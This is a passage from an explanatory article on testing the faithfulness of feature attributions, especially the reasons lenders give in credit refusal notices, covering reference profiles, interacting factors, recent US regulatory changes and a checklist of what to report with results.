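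4. Name the factors with the largest contributions.

In their illustration, a lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 25%. One simulated applicant has a probability of 85.8%, with these contributions:

| Factor | Contribution to the log-odds of default |
|---|---|
| Overdue accounts | 4.476 |
| Credit age | 1.785 |
| Credit inquiries | 0 |
| Utilization (how much of the available credit is in use) | −0.018 |
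| Balance | −0.328 |

Nair and colleagues identify two reasons, overdue accounts and credit age. Software that always listed three would add a wrong one whether it ordered factors by magnitude or by signed value. In magnitude order, the third reason would be the balance, which lowered the predicted risk. In signed order, it would be credit inquiries, which contributed nothing because the applicant and the reference profile had the same number of them. The software needs a rule that lists only factors that raised the predicted risk.

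Grouping features can also hide contributions with opposite signs. When Nair and colleagues scored the features separately, the same applicant's average card balance contributed 0.028 and the total balance −0.201.

### Which choices does the law support?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law supports a reference profile close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and should show the applicant where they fell short. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also makes this kind of comparison.

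The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its illustration uses the 75th percentile of each feature, a profile with a 1.6% probability of default. Another of the simulated applicants has a 29.4% probability of default. On the log-odds scale, this applicant is 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the threshold, so most of the difference that the contributions divide up is between a very safe applicant and one who barely qualifies.

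Even when the reference is near the threshold, the explanation can depend on which applicants it includes. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) compared simulated refused applicants with others who had only just passed. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and a utilization of 53%. Delinquency contributed most to this applicant's worse score when the reference was a broad sample of people who had just passed, but revolving credit contributed most when the reference was those with more similar delinquency histories, whose utilization averaged 27%.

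In both comparisons, the contributions added up exactly to the average difference in scores. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that this does not show that the reference was appropriate. They also warn that the lender can't determine from a large revolving credit contribution whether to name high utilization, a high balance or a low limit.

The law does not address factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization raise the log-odds by 4, but only in combination. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5. B-Shap gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the utilization would lower the log-odds by 4. If the utilization figure was misreported, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

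Applying common tests to this example shows that they favour different notices:

| Reasons named | Sum of B-Shap scores (high is good) | Sum of the factors' separate effects (high is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Delinquency and utilization | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Credit history and utilization | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.5 |

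Ranking factors by their separate effects is also unsafe, because it assigns no importance to factors that can replace each other. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law does not specify which ranking to use. Here the lender could avoid the choice by naming all four factors, which is within the number described as helpful in the official interpretation.

The paper also proves that the bank's procedure ranks notices of a given length in the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation. This version sets groups of factors to their reference values and checks whether the predicted risk falls further when a group includes more of the named reasons. Notices from the procedure get the best possible result by construction, so a lender could not use this test as independent evidence that its reasons are right. The paper examines only the choice of comparisons in this case and leaves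 the other two parts of the test to future work.

#### The rules in December 2026

US lenders still have a duty to give reasons after the CFPB amended Regulation B, which contains that duty, in April 2026. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the amendments took effect on 21 July and made three main changes. They removed the provisions on disparate impact (policies that put a protected group at a disadvantage, even unintentionally), narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special-purpose credit programmes run for profit. None of these changes concerns the notices in which lenders give their reasons. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups are challenging the amendments in federal court, as Rouzer reported in *Trump Administration Sued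 Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

In 2025 the CFPB also withdrew its guidance that the duty applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the statute and the official interpretation did not change.

Other rules affect how easily outsiders can check the reasons. The CFPB has dropped denial reasons from the data it collects on small-business lending, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. Colorado, by contrast, will require banks from 1 January 2027 to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). An applicant could then find a wrong utilization figure even if the notice did not mention it, but the data alone would not show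 whether the figure had affected the decision.

### Matching tests to claims

The table pairs four common claims with a test, an error that the test would miss, and a second test that can catch it.

| Claim | Suitable test | Error it would miss | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "These features matter most" | Deletion and insertion in signed order | Wrong signs that leave the order unchanged | Truthfulness |
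| "This feature counted against the output" | Remove that feature alone; the model score should rise | An effect hidden by another feature | Remove it again when random sets of other features are already missing |
| "Nothing else mattered" | Vary the unlisted features while the listed ones stay fixed, as in OpenXAI's test of unimportant features | An unlisted feature that could replace a listed one | Comprehensiveness |
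| "The scores add up to the change" | Compare the sum of the scores with the full score minus the baseline score | The right total divided wrongly among the features | Infidelity, removing one feature at a time |

The first claim is ambiguous. If "matter most" means "support the output most", signed order suits it, and the truthfulness test detects the shifted attribution, which deletion and insertion miss. If strong evidence against the output also counts, the tester should remove each feature alone and compare the absolute changes with the absolute scores. This correctly ranks E second in the five-feature example.

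Removing only one feature can fail to show the direction of its effect. Suppose that either D or E is enough to lower the model score by 4. Removing D alone changes nothing, because E still has its full effect. Removing D when E is already missing raises the score by 4, which shows that D can lower it. A reason in a loan notice is a claim that a factor raised the predicted risk, so giving that factor the value of an applicant who just passed should lower the risk. If the applicant wants to know what to change, the claim is about how small changes in the feature affect the risk, so the tester should raise and lower the feature slightly instead of removing it.

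The third claim can look true when it is false. In the Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, only comprehensiveness showed that something besides the marked words supported the prediction. The tester should remove only the listed features that support the output, because removing counter-evidence as well could cancel the fall in the model's score. A loan notice makes a weaker claim than "nothing else mattered", and the tester can check it by looking for an unlisted factor with a larger effect towards refusal than a listed one.

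Checking the total of an explanation's attributions takes a single subtraction, but passing is weak evidence of faithfulness. The compressed attribution passes this check but scores poorly on infidelity. The total is also less informative when software shortens the list of features. *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, which introduced a toolkit called LEAF, points out that SHAP's guarantee about the total holds only if the explanation keeps every feature. LEAF instead measures the gap between the model's output and the output that the shortened explanation predicts.

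In the five-feature example, the sparse attribution adds up to 1 instead of 2, so it should include an entry of 1 for "all other features". The omitted features can be important even when this remainder is small, because their effects can cancel, as those of A, D and E do.

### What to report with a result

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for studies that use attributions, based on the assumptions behind each method, such as its reference and what it means for a feature to be absent. A faithfulness test adds choices of its own. Besides naming the model score, researchers should report:

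- whether they ranked the features by signed or absolute score, and whether they recorded signed or absolute changes in the output;
- how many features scored zero and how many had no score, where each kind went in the ranking, and how they broke ties;
- the baseline for the test and, if it has one, for the attribution;
- the cut-off or the number of removal steps, whether they chose it before seeing the results, and how many features each explanation selected;
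- the average and spread of results for random orders with the same settings.

For the sparse attribution, a complete entry could read: "The deletion area was −0.8, averaged over ties, and the average for random orders was 2. We ordered features by signed score and used signed changes. Two features had scores and three did not, and we placed the unscored ones between the positive and negative scores. We removed all five features, using a baseline of 0."
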